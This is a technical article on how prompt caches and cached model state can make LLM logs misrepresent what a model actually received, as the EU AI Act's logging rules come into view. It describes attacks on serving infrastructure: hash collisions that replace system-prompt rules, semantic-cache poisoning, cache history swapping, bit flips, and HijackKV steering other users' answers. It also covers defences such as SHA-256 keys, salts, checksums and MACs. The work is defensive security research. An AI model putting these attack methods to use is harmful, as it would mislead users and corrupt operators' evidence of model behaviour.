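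Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The start date depends on the type of system, and legislators can change it, so operators should check the current consolidated text. Article 12 doesn't prescribe hash chains or signatures, so a system can record every required event and still allow the operator to rewrite the log afterwards.

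## Making a prompt cache return the state for the right text

Prompt caching, also called prefix caching, often relies on the same kind of hash chain that protects a log. The server uses the chain to find the KV cache of an earlier request with the same opening tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and most open-source serving programs use prompt caching, according to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*. It saves the most work for long system prompts and for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step.

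The log doesn't show this reuse. The server looks up the stored vectors by key, and if the key leads to the wrong entry, $T = P$ still holds but $C \approx F(P)$ doesn't.

### How the server finds a stored block

vLLM divides each prompt into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and caches only full blocks. It computes each block's key from the previous block's key, the token numbers in the block, and any extra keys. The extra keys cover whatever else affects the state, such as the hash of an image or the ID of an adapter (a small add-on that changes the model's weights). With $x_j$ for the tokens of block $j$ and $e_j$ for its extra keys, the key is

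$$k_j = H(k_{j-1} \,\|\, x_j \,\|\, e_j)$$

When a request arrives, the server computes the keys in order and looks each one up. If it finds a match, it points the request to the stored block. At the first miss it stops looking, and the model prefills everything from there on.

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, and the first 40 are the same as in an earlier request. The first two 16-token blocks match, so the server reuses the state for 32 tokens. The third block shares only its first eight tokens with the stored block, so it has a different key, and the model has to compute the state for tokens 33 to 50.

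Chaining gives a sentence a different key when the text before it differs. This is necessary because the sentence's cached vectors depend on that text.

Images need an extra key because the prompt contains the same placeholder tokens for every image. In vLLM's example, one image takes up 41 placeholders across four blocks, and each block's key includes the image's hash. Without the hash, the server could reuse one image's state for another.

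If the server reuses cached state only for an identical opening, the model's input stays the same. Because of the causal mask, the first 32 tokens in the example have the same keys and values whatever follows them. According to vLLM, caching "won't change model outputs", which is true apart from rounding differences that can arise when the server prefills 18 tokens instead of 50.

All 60 of Yamamoto and Matsuura's control runs matched their baselines with prefix caching turned on. But both runs in each comparison followed a warm-up and probably read the same stored blocks, so the result is good evidence that reusing cached blocks gives repeatable output, and weaker evidence that the output is exactly the same as from a fresh prefill.

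### When two texts have the same key

A hash has a fixed number of bits, so different inputs can have the same hash, which is called a collision. If the server compares only keys, it can't distinguish a collision from a real match.

Suppose the third block of a company's system prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100. An earlier prompt had the same first two blocks, but its third block allowed refunds of any size. If the two third blocks have the same key, the server loads the state stored for the earlier block, and the model processes the rest of the prompt from that state. The model then approves a $900 refund. The log contains the rule, the recorded token numbers include it, and the log's hash chain is intact, but the model never had access to the rule.

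### Two faults in vLLM

In February 2025 the developers of vLLM disclosed a fault that made it practical to cause such collisions on purpose. The entry for it in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-25183*, describes the impact as the use of a cache "generated using different content".

vLLM computed its keys with Python's built-in hash function. The first block has no parent, so vLLM used Python's empty value, `None`, in place of a parent key. Starting with Python 3.12, the hash of `None` is a fixed number, which made the keys predictable. Someone who knew a prompt in use could fill the cache in advance with different text that had the same key. Version 0.7.2 fixed this with a starting value that changes each time vLLM starts.

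OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the fault's severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. The rating reflects the difficulty of the attack and its limited direct effect on the service, but doesn't measure how misleading the resulting log would be. The log should include the versions of vLLM and Python the server ran, because an investigator who relies on a log from that period needs to know both.

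CVE-2025-46722, disclosed in May 2025, arose because vLLM hashed an image's pixel data but left out its width, height and colour mode. As OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025) explains, an image of 30 by 100 pixels could therefore have the same hash as one of 100 by 30. vLLM also left out the palette that some image formats use to map stored numbers to colours. Video had the same problem, but audio didn't, because vLLM converts audio to a single sequence of values.

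OSV rates this fault 4.2, or medium. It affected versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* warns of "inconsistent or unexpected output" and lists no adequate workaround. A stronger hash function wouldn't have helped, because vLLM passed it identical data for the two images. If an operator logs image hashes as evidence of what the model received, those hashes also need to cover the dimensions and colours.

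### How likely an accidental collision is

For a good hash function, the chance of an accidental collision depends on the number of bits and the number of stored blocks. With $n$ blocks there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each pair has one chance in $2^b$ of sharing a $b$-bit key. The chance of at least one collision is therefore about

$$p \approx 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n^2}{2 \cdot 2^b}\right)$$

This is called the birthday bound. For a billion blocks, $n^2/2$ is $5 \times 10^{17}$. A 64-bit hash has about $1.84 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, so the exponent is about 0.027.

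| Key length | Chance of any accidental collision among a billion blocks |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2.7% |
| 128 bits | About $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| 256 bits | About $4 \times 10^{-60}$ |

For Qwen3-8B, a billion blocks would take up about 2.4 petabytes, so a single server holds far fewer. OSV estimates that a cache of 50,000 messages, with an average prompt of 300 tokens, would have one accidental collision per trillion requests. The same reasoning gives this figure. Each prompt has about 19 blocks, so the cache holds about 940,000, and a new request creates about 18 million pairs. Dividing that by the number of 64-bit values gives one chance in a trillion.

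Short keys are much more likely to collide. LMCache, an add-on that stores KV caches for vLLM, reduced each image's hash to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. The birthday bound predicts a first collision after about 321 images on average. VulDB's *Submit #831641*, which disclosed the fault, describes tests in which it came after about 258. A service that asks the same question about thousands of pictures could therefore mix them up even without an attacker.

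### Why an adversary does much better than chance

The birthday bound assumes that hashes behave like random draws, so it applies to accidental collisions. An adversary can choose inputs and test them for collisions on their own computer before sending anything to the server.

Non-cryptographic hash functions are designed to be fast and to spread ordinary data evenly, not to stop someone from working backwards from a desired hash to a matching input. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, the only known way to find a matching input is trial and error. For an ideal 64-bit hash, matching one particular key would take about $2^{64}$ attempts, or nearly 600 years at a billion per second.

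*Cache Me, Catch You*, which Wu, Ying and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports that finding a collision in vLLM's old hash function took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05. In tests on vLLM 0.6.4 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the server returned the wrong cached block every time.

In the researchers' tests, these collisions also changed the model's answers. In one test, the model reviewed code that imported a malicious package. It warned about the package when the cache held nothing relevant, but not when the cache held a colliding block from harmless code. In another, a block containing the malicious import had the same key as the first block of the same prompt, and the model overlooked the import. The image fault had a similar effect. Asked whether a picture contained a dog, a model found the dog when the cache was empty, but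 not when the cache held a different image with the same hash.

A reader of these logs would see a dangerous import or a dog in the input, followed by an answer that missed it. The obvious explanation would be that the model was careless or dishonest.

The researchers ran these tests on their own machines, with no other users competing for cache space, so the 100% hit rate doesn't predict how often an attack on a busy service would work. They also couldn't examine closed services such as OpenAI's, whose hash functions aren't public.

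### Four design rules and how well vendors follow them

Wu, Ying and colleagues surveyed ten frameworks. Seven had a prefix cache, and the other three stored complete answers instead of KV caches. The researchers judged five of the seven open to collisions: vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI. They derived four rules for a safe cache from the faults they found.

| Rule | Meaning | What can happen without it |
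|---|---|---|
| Sound serialisation | If two inputs become the same bytes, they must be equivalent | Two images of different shapes have the same key |
| Separate namespaces | Different tenants' keys must differ | One customer's entry reaches another customer |
| Collision-resistant hashing | Different bytes must have different keys, except with negligible probability | A chosen text replaces part of a system prompt |
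| Safe retrieval | The server returns an entry only if the match satisfies the other rules | A question gets the answer to a different question |

Serialisation here means turning an input into the string of bytes that the server hashes. A tenant is a customer or group of users that shares the server with others.

The researchers reported their findings to seven projects, and six confirmed them. By publication, vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache had adopted fixes. vLLM first added the random starting value, then offered SHA-256 and made it the default in version 0.11. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, adopted the new method for serialising images and other media.

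Similar faults have appeared since. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) covers the 16-bit hash in LMCache, which affected versions 0.3.1 to 0.5.4 and was fixed in 0.5.5. OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) covers a fault in how SGLang, another serving program, hashes data for its cache. According to the original report, VulDB's *Submit #831438*, the key left out the data's shape and number format, the version of the program that processed it, and the tenant. In late October 2026 the OSV entry still listed the SGLang fix as awaiting acceptance. Both OSV entries rate the risk as low and describe the attack as requiring local access. Even so, an operator who has updated vLLM also needs to check every add-on that computes its own keys.

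### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for questions that are merely similar. When it finds a match, it returns the stored answer without running a model on the new question.

The cache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

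$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If the stored prompt that best matches the new one scores above a threshold, the cache returns its stored answer. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache stores the new prompt with that answer. In GPTCache, the largest open-source cache of this kind, a second model rescores the five best matches before the cache decides. The default threshold is 0.8.

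Suppose a customer asks how to cancel an annual plan, and the cache returns the answer it stored for someone with a monthly plan. The log contains a question and a wrong answer, but the server never assembled a prompt from this question or computed a KV cache for it, so neither equality applies. The answer is evidence of how the model responded to the earlier customer.

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, NDSS 2026) lists agents' tool calls, program code and database queries among the uses of semantic caching. An agent could therefore run a query that a model wrote in response to someone else's request. AWS, Azure and Alibaba all offer semantic caching to companies that build on their clouds.

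The researchers tested whether one user could plant an answer that other users would receive. Each cache held 1,000 other questions, and they repeated each test 500 times. Depending on the method, they succeeded in 76 to 87% of attempts on AWS, 85 to 91% on Azure and 77 to 93% on Alibaba. In GPTCache, they also got planted answers returned for 95.7% of rewordings of the targeted questions, without knowing the cache's settings. That test covered only 20 targets, with 20 rewordings of each.

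A busy service replaces its entries quickly, which limits how long a planted answer lasts. Alibaba's default is ten seconds. The attack's success rate hardly changed until the threshold passed 0.95, and a threshold that strict would also make the cache find fewer legitimate matches.

Filters that inspected each question by itself performed poorly, because many of the planted questions looked harmless. Three existing kinds of filter averaged between 0.37 and 0.53 on the F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Wu, Wang and colleagues scored about 0.87 on the simplest form of the attack by checking whether the stored answer was a likely response to the new question. This check works best for factual questions. If someone asks which headset is best, an answer that promotes an obscure brand can look natural.

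Wu, Ying and colleagues tried a more direct check, in which a small language model reviewed each match before the cache returned the answer. In a customer-service test with GPTCache, the review reduced the average success rate of planted entries from 66% to 27%. It delays an answer by 0.2 to 3 seconds, which offsets part of the time the cache saves.

### What an operator can do, and what it costs

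A cryptographic hash is the improvement that adds the least overhead. In a forum thread, *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, the contributor who proposed SHA-256 for vLLM reported that hashing 50,000 tokens on an Intel Xeon processor took 7.8 milliseconds with SHA-256 and 1.5 with the old function. On an Apple M2 it took about 3.6 milliseconds instead of 0.8. The keys also take little memory, since each is 32 bytes and identifies a block of about 2.4 megabytes for Qwen3-8B. vLLM still offers a faster non-cryptographic hash, with a warning about collisions, but there is little reason to use it on a server whose logs may become evidence.

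A server can also compare the tokens themselves. SGLang's prefix cache stores token sequences in a tree and finds the longest match, which prevents collisions between different texts. Collisions between images are still possible because the server inserts a number derived from each image's hash into the token sequence.

A random starting value adds no computing time. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that, with one in place, an attacker targeting the old hash function would have to send about a trillion messages, which would cost $88 million. The value has to stay secret, and servers that share a cache have to use the same one.

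To limit who can share cached blocks, vLLM can add a string called a salt to the first block's key. Each later key depends on the one before it, so the salt changes them all, and requests with different salts can't reuse each other's blocks. The salt isn't part of the prompt, so it doesn't affect the answer. By default there is no salt, and all tenants share one cache.

vLLM says that salts protect users "without compromising performance", but this is true only among requests with the same salt. Each tenant needs its own copy of a common system prompt. For Qwen3-8B, a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about 0.3 GB, so 100 tenants with separate salts need about 30 GB. Salts also don't prevent collisions within a tenant, so they complement a strong hash but don't replace it. For a semantic cache, separating users costs even more. One person rarely asks the same question twice, so most of the savings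 come from sharing answers between people.

Complete serialisation takes little computing time, but developers have to keep it up to date and review each new type of input. The key has to cover everything that can change the state, including an image's dimensions and colours, the adapter and the version of the image processor. Converting every image to one standard colour format before hashing removes the palette problem.

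Logging cache hits would let an investigator find a wrong match afterwards. The researchers confirmed the cause in the code-review test by reading the cache log. The log needs the ID of the request that created each reused block, so that an investigator can compare the token numbers of the two requests. Keys alone wouldn't reveal a collision, because colliding texts have the same key. At 16 bytes per ID, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 100 kilobytes, a quarter of the space that the token numbers need. The earlier request may belong to another customer, in which case the investigator needs permission to read it. Separate salts avoid this problem. If the token numbers match, the server chose the right block, but someone could still have altered the block after the server stored it.

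For a semantic cache, the log has to mark every answer that came from storage and include the original question, its request ID and the similarity score. Anyone using the logs to study a model's behaviour can then exclude these answers.

An operator can also turn caching off for a safety test or another run that must produce reliable evidence. For a semantic cache, this means one model call per question. Turning off a prefix cache adds computation that grows with the length of the conversation. If an agent makes 50 calls while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the server prefills about 2.5 million tokens without caching. That is 25 times as many as with caching, which lets the server compute the state of each token about once.

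## Detecting cached state that was altered after it was computed

A server can find the right cached block and still give the model the wrong state if the vectors in the block have changed since the model computed them. The lookup key and the logged token numbers don't depend on these vectors, so they stay the same, and only the second equality, $C \approx F(P)$, fails. Software bugs, memory faults and intruders can cause this.

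### Blocks overwritten by software bugs

In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 bugs from the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang that caused wrong reads or writes in the KV cache. They also found eight new ones. None of the 29 crashed the server.

A serving program reserves one large area of graphics memory and divides it into blocks. It counts how many requests are using each block and keeps a table of each request's blocks. If the count or the table is wrong, one request can write into another's block. The hardware raises no error, because the address is still inside the reserved area.

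In one SGLang bug, the program released a finished request's block although the prefix cache still held it. The block contained the state for "It is". A new request reused the block and replaced that state with the state for "I see". A third request that began with "It is" then matched the old key and read the state for "I see".

KVGuard, Cheong and colleagues' checking tool, keeps a separate record of which requests may read or write each block and which of the block's entries the server has filled since it last assigned the block. The tool compares every assignment and access with this record. It caught all 29 bugs and raised no false alarms. It slowed text generation on a 14-billion-parameter model by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, but made a one-billion-parameter model up to 3.7 times slower. The researchers intend it for testing and for debugging after an incident. These bugs are another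 reason to log the exact version of the serving program.

### Replacing part of the history

Someone with write access to the cache can make larger and more deliberate changes. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) tested History Swapping, which replaces part of the cache with state computed from a different text. They assume the attacker can read and write cached vectors in storage or in transit between devices, but can't change the prompt or the weights. Few people have that access, apart from insiders and intruders who have already taken over a machine that stores caches.

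The prompt asked for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the answer, the researchers overwrote the most recent part of the cache with state from a text about the life cycle of stars. They varied the swap's timing, size and layers, as well as the length of the answer, which gave 324 configurations across four Qwen 3 models. The answer changed topic in 64 of the configurations.

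In all 64 configurations where the swap changed the topic, it replaced every layer. Swaps that replaced only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The settings imply that 108 configurations replaced every layer, so about 59% of those succeeded, compared with 20% overall.

The 64 answers followed three patterns. Some moved to stars immediately and stayed there, while others moved to stars and later returned to coffee. In the third pattern, the model kept writing about coffee for a while before it changed topic, for about 800 tokens in one Qwen3-8B run. An investigator would probably look for the cause just before the topic changed and find nothing there. Some other swaps made the model repeat itself without changing the topic.

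These tests used one pair of topics and one family of models, and each ended after a single answer. They can't show whether a swap with no visible effect would surface in a later turn, or whether other models respond the same way. Coffee and stars are so different that a reader would notice the change. Removing one rule from an agent's instructions would be harder to notice, and the study provides no evidence on whether a swap could do that. The researchers also didn't test quantised caches or caches with evicted entries.

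Less structured changes also have an effect. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* that adding noise to cached keys, rotating them or setting them to zero shifted the outputs of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B and lowered scores on some tasks.

### One flipped bit

A memory fault can be as small as a single bit. In bfloat16, an ordinary stored number has the value

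$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right)$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ the 8-bit exponent and $m$ the 7-bit fraction. The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. In their first study, Yamamoto and Matsuura ran 150 trials for each of the 16 positions, or 2,400 in total. The table gives their results for four positions, with the effect on the number 0.375 as an example.

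| Flipped bit | 0.375 becomes | Answers that changed | Trials with incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.377 | 20% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.25 | 43% | 0 of 150 |
| Sign bit | −0.375 | 46% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest exponent bit | About $1.3 \times 10^{38}$ | 92% | 127 of 150 |

Even the change from 0.375 to 0.377 can alter an answer. Two candidates for the next token sometimes have almost the same probability, so a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on the new choice. In one trial, the original answer gave "Hydrogen" and "Helium" as examples of an atom's name, and the altered one gave "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen". Only changes to the three highest exponent bits produced incoherent text in more than 1% of trials, so damage at the other 13 bit positions is hard to notice.

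A flip affects only requests that share the damaged prefix. In 120 further trials, requests with a different prefix received exactly the same answers as before. An operator who watches average quality across a server could therefore miss a fault that affects every user of one application.

The effect also didn't fade. In each of 240 runs on two models, the researchers flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests, and the share of changed answers stayed level. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the server repairs the bit. But the result doesn't show what happens after the first 100 requests to the same block.

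### From changed answers to wrong answers

A changed answer can still be correct. Yamamoto and Matsuura's *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (November 2026) reported how often a bit flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They flipped bits at 30 random places in Qwen3-8B's cached values for a system prompt. The results were almost the same for the highest fraction bit and the sign bit.

| Task | Changed, per 1,000 correct answers | Became wrong, per 1,000 correct answers | Share of changes that did harm |
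|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python programming) | 130 | 3 | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice reasoning) | 640 | 38 | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 5 | 3 | 59% |

The length of the answers probably explains much of the difference. A program can use different variable names and still pass its tests, but a trivia answer has only a few words, so changing them often changes the answer. The trivia figure is somewhat too high because the scoring marked some misspelled or reworded answers as wrong. It is 47% by the researchers' own reading. The programming figure is uncertain because it comes from 20 failures on four problems.

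Most failures occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a flip, which the researchers identified by sampling 16 unflipped answers to each question. On TriviaQA, such questions made up 11% of the tests and all 204 failures. On MMLU-Pro, they made up half of the tests and 627 of the 659 failures. In a log, such a failure looks like an ordinary mistake on a hard question. Undamaged servers produce similar failures. Changing only which requests the server processed together made 1.5% of MMLU-Pro answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip.

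A flip can also weaken a rule in the system prompt. The prompt prohibited medical advice, but with 11 of the 30 flips the model refused a medical question and then made a medical claim. All the failures came from two of the 100 test requests, so they don't indicate how often this would happen in practice.

If $N$ requests read the damaged block and a fraction $h$ of their answers become wrong, the flip causes about $hN$ failures. At the MMLU-Pro rate, 10,000 requests would give 380 wrong answers. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite traces from one large provider in which 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but system-prompt blocks stayed in use for up to 20 hours. They conclude that operators should check the blocks themselves, because monitoring the answers would rarely reveal the fault.

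### Simulated and physical faults

Both bit-flip studies changed the bits in software. An attacker could try to flip them physically with Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker would have to find out that the prompt is cached, flip the right bit, and place the flip in the right block. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, researchers have shown how to detect a cached prompt and flip bits at some positions, but nobody has shown that a flip can reach a chosen long-lived shared block.

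*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping one bit in a single request's short-lived cache steered classification answers to a chosen option almost every time on five models. The researchers also made such a flip physically on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. No one has shown Rowhammer flips on graphics processors with high-bandwidth memory, which large AI data centres commonly use.

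In April 2026 Yamamoto and Matsuura sent vLLM's maintainers a patch that checks cached blocks. The maintainers declined it because they considered a Rowhammer attack implausible in current deployments. The patch would have been useful even without an attack, because memory also fails on its own and some of the bugs that Cheong and colleagues collected overwrite shared blocks, though the maintainers' view is reasonable for a deliberate attack on a chosen block.

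### A checksum on every cache hit

The patch uses a checksum, a short value computed from a block's contents. For a block with contents $C_j$, it works as follows:

1. After the graphics processor has finished writing a full block, the server copies the keys and values from all layers and computes $d_j = H(C_j)$.
2. The server stores $d_j$ with the block's other details.
3. Each time a request matches the block, the server computes the checksum again from the current contents.
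4. If the two values differ, the server evicts the block and the model recomputes it from the tokens.

In Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, the checksum caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. The server generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference they attribute to measurement noise.

The check may add overhead on other systems. In this test, the server handled one request at a time, the shared prompt had only about 100 tokens, and the machine's main and graphics processors used the same memory. Most servers would first have to copy each block from graphics memory to main memory, and they would have to check many requests at the same time.

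The time needed to copy and hash a cache grows with the length of the cached text. Suppose the connection carries 50 GB per second and one processor core can hash 2 GB per second. For the 14.7 GB cache of a 100,000-token conversation with Qwen3-8B, copying would take about 0.3 seconds and hashing about seven. For a 2,000-token system prompt, the two steps together would take about 0.15 seconds. To reduce the time, an operator could use a faster hash function, compute the hash on the graphics processor, or check only the prompts that many requests share.

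Evicting a damaged block repairs the cache but destroys the evidence, so the server should save a copy of the block first. It should also log which requests have read the block since its last successful check, so that an investigator can tell which transcripts the fault may have affected.

### Why a checksum doesn't stop an intruder

A checksum protects well against accidental changes. But an intruder who can write to both the block and its stored checksum can replace both so that the next comparison succeeds, just as someone who can rewrite a whole log can recompute its hashes. Ganesh and colleagues assume an attacker with write access to stored caches, and a checksum kept in the same storage would offer little protection against that attacker.

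A MAC prevents this substitution, because an intruder without the secret key $k$ can't compute a matching tag for the altered block. As with a log's signing key, the operator has to keep $k$ where the intruder can't use it.

Even so, someone could copy a block together with its valid tag from another conversation. The tag therefore has to cover the block's context too, as it does for an encrypted reasoning block tied to its conversation. In simplified form, the tag is

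$$\tau_j = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c_j \,\|\, a_j \,\|\, \tau_{j-1})$$

where $c_j$ is the encrypted block, $a_j$ describes where it belongs and $\tau_{j-1}$ is the previous block's tag.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues built a system of this kind, VeilKV, in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026). It encrypts each block and then computes the tag from the encrypted data. When a request needs the block, a trusted program checks the tag before decrypting anything. The tag covers the model, the tokenizer, the preceding tokens, the layer and the block's position. For the private part of a conversation, it also covers the owner and a nonce (a number used only once). Moving a block to another model, user or conversation makes the check fail, even if its contents are unchanged. Users can still share a public system prompt, because each private chain starts from the prompt's last tag.

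The researchers changed identifying details, altered encrypted bytes and cut stored data short, and the system rejected all 493,640 attempts. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but the tests didn't cover theft of the key. The prototype only simulates the hardware that would release the key. It also assumes that nobody can restore an older copy of its list of used nonces. Restoring one could let an old request pass as new.

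VeilKV is slow compared with the time a server takes to generate a few tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B and inputs of 32 to 767 tokens, the median time was 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and 37 to 494 milliseconds to recover it. The test stored numbers at 32 bits, twice the usual size. Even at 16 bits, recovering 100,000 tokens at a similar rate would take half a minute or more. An operator might accept that delay for a cache on disk or one that moves between machines, but would be unlikely to accept it at every step of an agent's work.

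### Error correction in hardware

Memory with error-correcting codes (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair faults. Researchers believe that NVIDIA's workstation cards store one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data. The code can correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three or more bits flip, the hardware may miss the error or change the data to another wrong value.

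In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer on four models of these cards. With ECC off, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte units. With ECC on, an A6000 had about one detected but uncorrectable error per hour. Such an error shuts down the graphics processor, but programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the shutdown. Silent errors were much rarer. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite a count of 94 detected errors to one silent corruption on this card.

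Error-correcting code (ECC) memory doesn't protect against software that writes the wrong data, because the hardware computes new check bits for whatever a program writes. ECC therefore would not detect a conversation history that had been swapped for another, or a block that a bug had overwritten.

A security notice from OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, summarises NVIDIA's advice to turn ECC on but not to treat it as complete protection. The notice also recommends monitoring ECC errors, unexpected resets and memory rows that the hardware has replaced. If the operator logs when these events happen, an investigator can check whether any occurred around the time of a suspicious answer.

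### Changes after the check

A checksum or MAC check can't detect changes made to a block between the check and the model's later read. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's design, the main processor checks the block when it schedules a request, so the check misses a bit flip that occurs after the check but before the graphics processor reads the block. Another request may also reuse a new block before the server has computed the block's first checksum.

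The researchers say their method limits the damage to one batch of requests. Even within one batch, a flip early in a long answer can affect the rest of it, because the model rereads the prompt's cached state for each new token.

A check that runs only on cache hits never examines state that no later request reuses. CacheTrap changed the cache of a running request, and History Swapping changed the cache of an answer in progress, so this check would have missed both while the model was writing. VeilKV has the same limitation once it has decrypted a block into graphics memory. A second check at the end of each answer would catch many such changes, since a flipped bit usually stays flipped, but it would double the checking overhead.

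### State that was wrong when first stored

A checksum or MAC computed on a block that already contains an error won't reveal the error, just as a hash chain won't reveal that a log entry was false when it was added. In one vLLM bug that Cheong and colleagues describe, the server loaded only one of two required blocks from main memory but marked both as ready, and the model read whatever was in the other block. If the server had computed a checksum at that point, every later check would have passed. Nine of the 29 bugs involved reading entries that the server hadn't filled.

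An error can also spread into new blocks. If the model reads a damaged system prompt while processing a user's message, the message's keys and values can be wrong too, and the server stores them with a matching checksum. Evicting the damaged block doesn't remove these new blocks, and their lookup keys remain valid. After a failed check, the server should also evict every block computed from the damaged one since its last successful check. If it doesn't know which blocks those are, it has to evict everything that follows the damaged block in any cached conversation.

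## Cached state that carries more than its text

A cached block can carry information that isn't in the conversation's prompt, even if the block hasn't changed since the model computed it. This happens when a server reuses a passage's vectors after different text, because the vectors still reflect the text that originally came before the passage. Ordinary prefix caching avoids the problem by requiring all the preceding tokens to match, but some newer systems drop that condition to save time.

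### How a deleted sentence can still have an effect

Suppose a model reads "The refund limit is $500. The same limit applies to damaged goods." When it processes "limit" in the second sentence, it attends partly to "$500" in the first. The attention output for "limit" then includes part of the value vector for "$500", and the next layer computes the key and value of "limit" from the result.

The server now deletes the first sentence's cache entries and keeps the second's. Later tokens can no longer attend to "$500", but they can attend to "limit", whose vectors still reflect the amount. If the limit had been $50, the second sentence would have the same text but different cached vectors.

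Zhu and colleagues call the state of a passage computed after other text its conditioned cache, and the state of the same passage computed alone its plain cache. For a first passage $R_1$ and a second passage $R_2$,

$$C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2} = \big[C(R_1 \,\|\, R_2)\big]_{R_2}, \qquad C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2} = C(R_2), \qquad \Delta_{R_2} = C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2} - C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}$$

The subscript on the bracket restricts it to the entries for the tokens of $R_2$. The difference, $\Delta_{R_2}$, is what remains of $R_1$ in those entries after the server deletes $R_1$.

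Before subtracting, the software has to allow for position. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on where its token stands in the prompt. To move a cached passage, the server rotates its keys again:

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Rot}(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})\,\tilde{k}_{\text{old}}$$

The values need no adjustment. This makes the model treat the passage as if it were in its new position, but it doesn't remove any information carried over from the old context.

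Zhu and colleagues tested whether the remainder carries specific information. They wrote pairs of first passages that differed only in one value and followed both with the same second passage, which didn't give the value. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered a question using state derived from one or the other conditioned cache, without access to either first passage. In 83 of 96 pairs, the odds shifted towards the value in the deleted passage. Switching between the two states changed the relative odds of the two values by a factor of about two on average. The factor was almost five for questions about whether one statement follows from another, and only 1.1 for arithmetic. The test measured only the relative odds of two answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would have written the wrong one.

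### Systems that separate state from its context

A company that answers questions from its own documents puts the same document into many prompts, but the text before it usually differs, so prefix caching saves little computation. Position-independent reuse stores the cache of each chunk of text and reuses it wherever the same tokens appear. LMCache offers a commercial version of one such method, CacheBlend.

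Other systems, such as log-augmented generation, reuse reasoning. The server keeps the cache of a model's final response and supplies it when a similar question arrives. It doesn't keep the reasoning that led to the response, but the response's cache is still conditioned on that reasoning. In a third kind of system, agents pass caches to each other instead of written messages.

Reusing a document's cache after different text causes a state mismatch even when nobody has interfered. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a passage's cache when computed after various texts with its cache when computed alone. On average the keys differed by about 50% and the values by about 25%.

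The mismatch also lowers accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% correctly when it processed the whole prompt from scratch. When the server took 30% of the context from reused chunks, accuracy fell to 58%. It was 68% when CacheBlend recomputed a tenth of the reused tokens. The log of a question the model got wrong because of reuse would contain the right facts in the prompt, followed by a wrong answer.

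### HijackKV and shared documents

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether one user could change another user's answers through a shared document. The adversary sends an ordinary request that places text of their choosing before the document. The server stores the document's cache, which is conditioned on that text, and reuses it when another user's prompt contains the same document. None of the adversary's text appears in the second user's prompt.

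The main tests used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, two general and two medical, with Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers report an average success rate of 94%, which in their detailed results matches the share of answers that changed at all. The share that changed to the specific wrong answer the adversary wanted averages about 90%. Most of these runs recomputed some of the reused tokens.

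The effect also persisted through 2,048 tokens of unrelated text, after which Llama-3.1-8B still gave the chosen wrong answer to just under half of the HotpotQA questions. An investigator who read only the latest turns of such a conversation would miss the cause.

To achieve these rates, the adversary needs a copy of the target model to prepare the text. When the researchers prepared it on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against six other models, most answers still changed, but only 9 to 46% changed to the one the adversary wanted. The server also has to share caches between users, and the adversary's version of the document has to be cached before an honest one. Popular documents are probably cached already, and obscure ones are rarely requested again, so Zhang and colleagues expect moderately shared files to be most exposed. They ran the tests offline, so the success rate on a busy service is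 unknown. Systems that encode every document by itself are less exposed, because each cache depends only on the document's own text.

### Reasoning that the server has discarded

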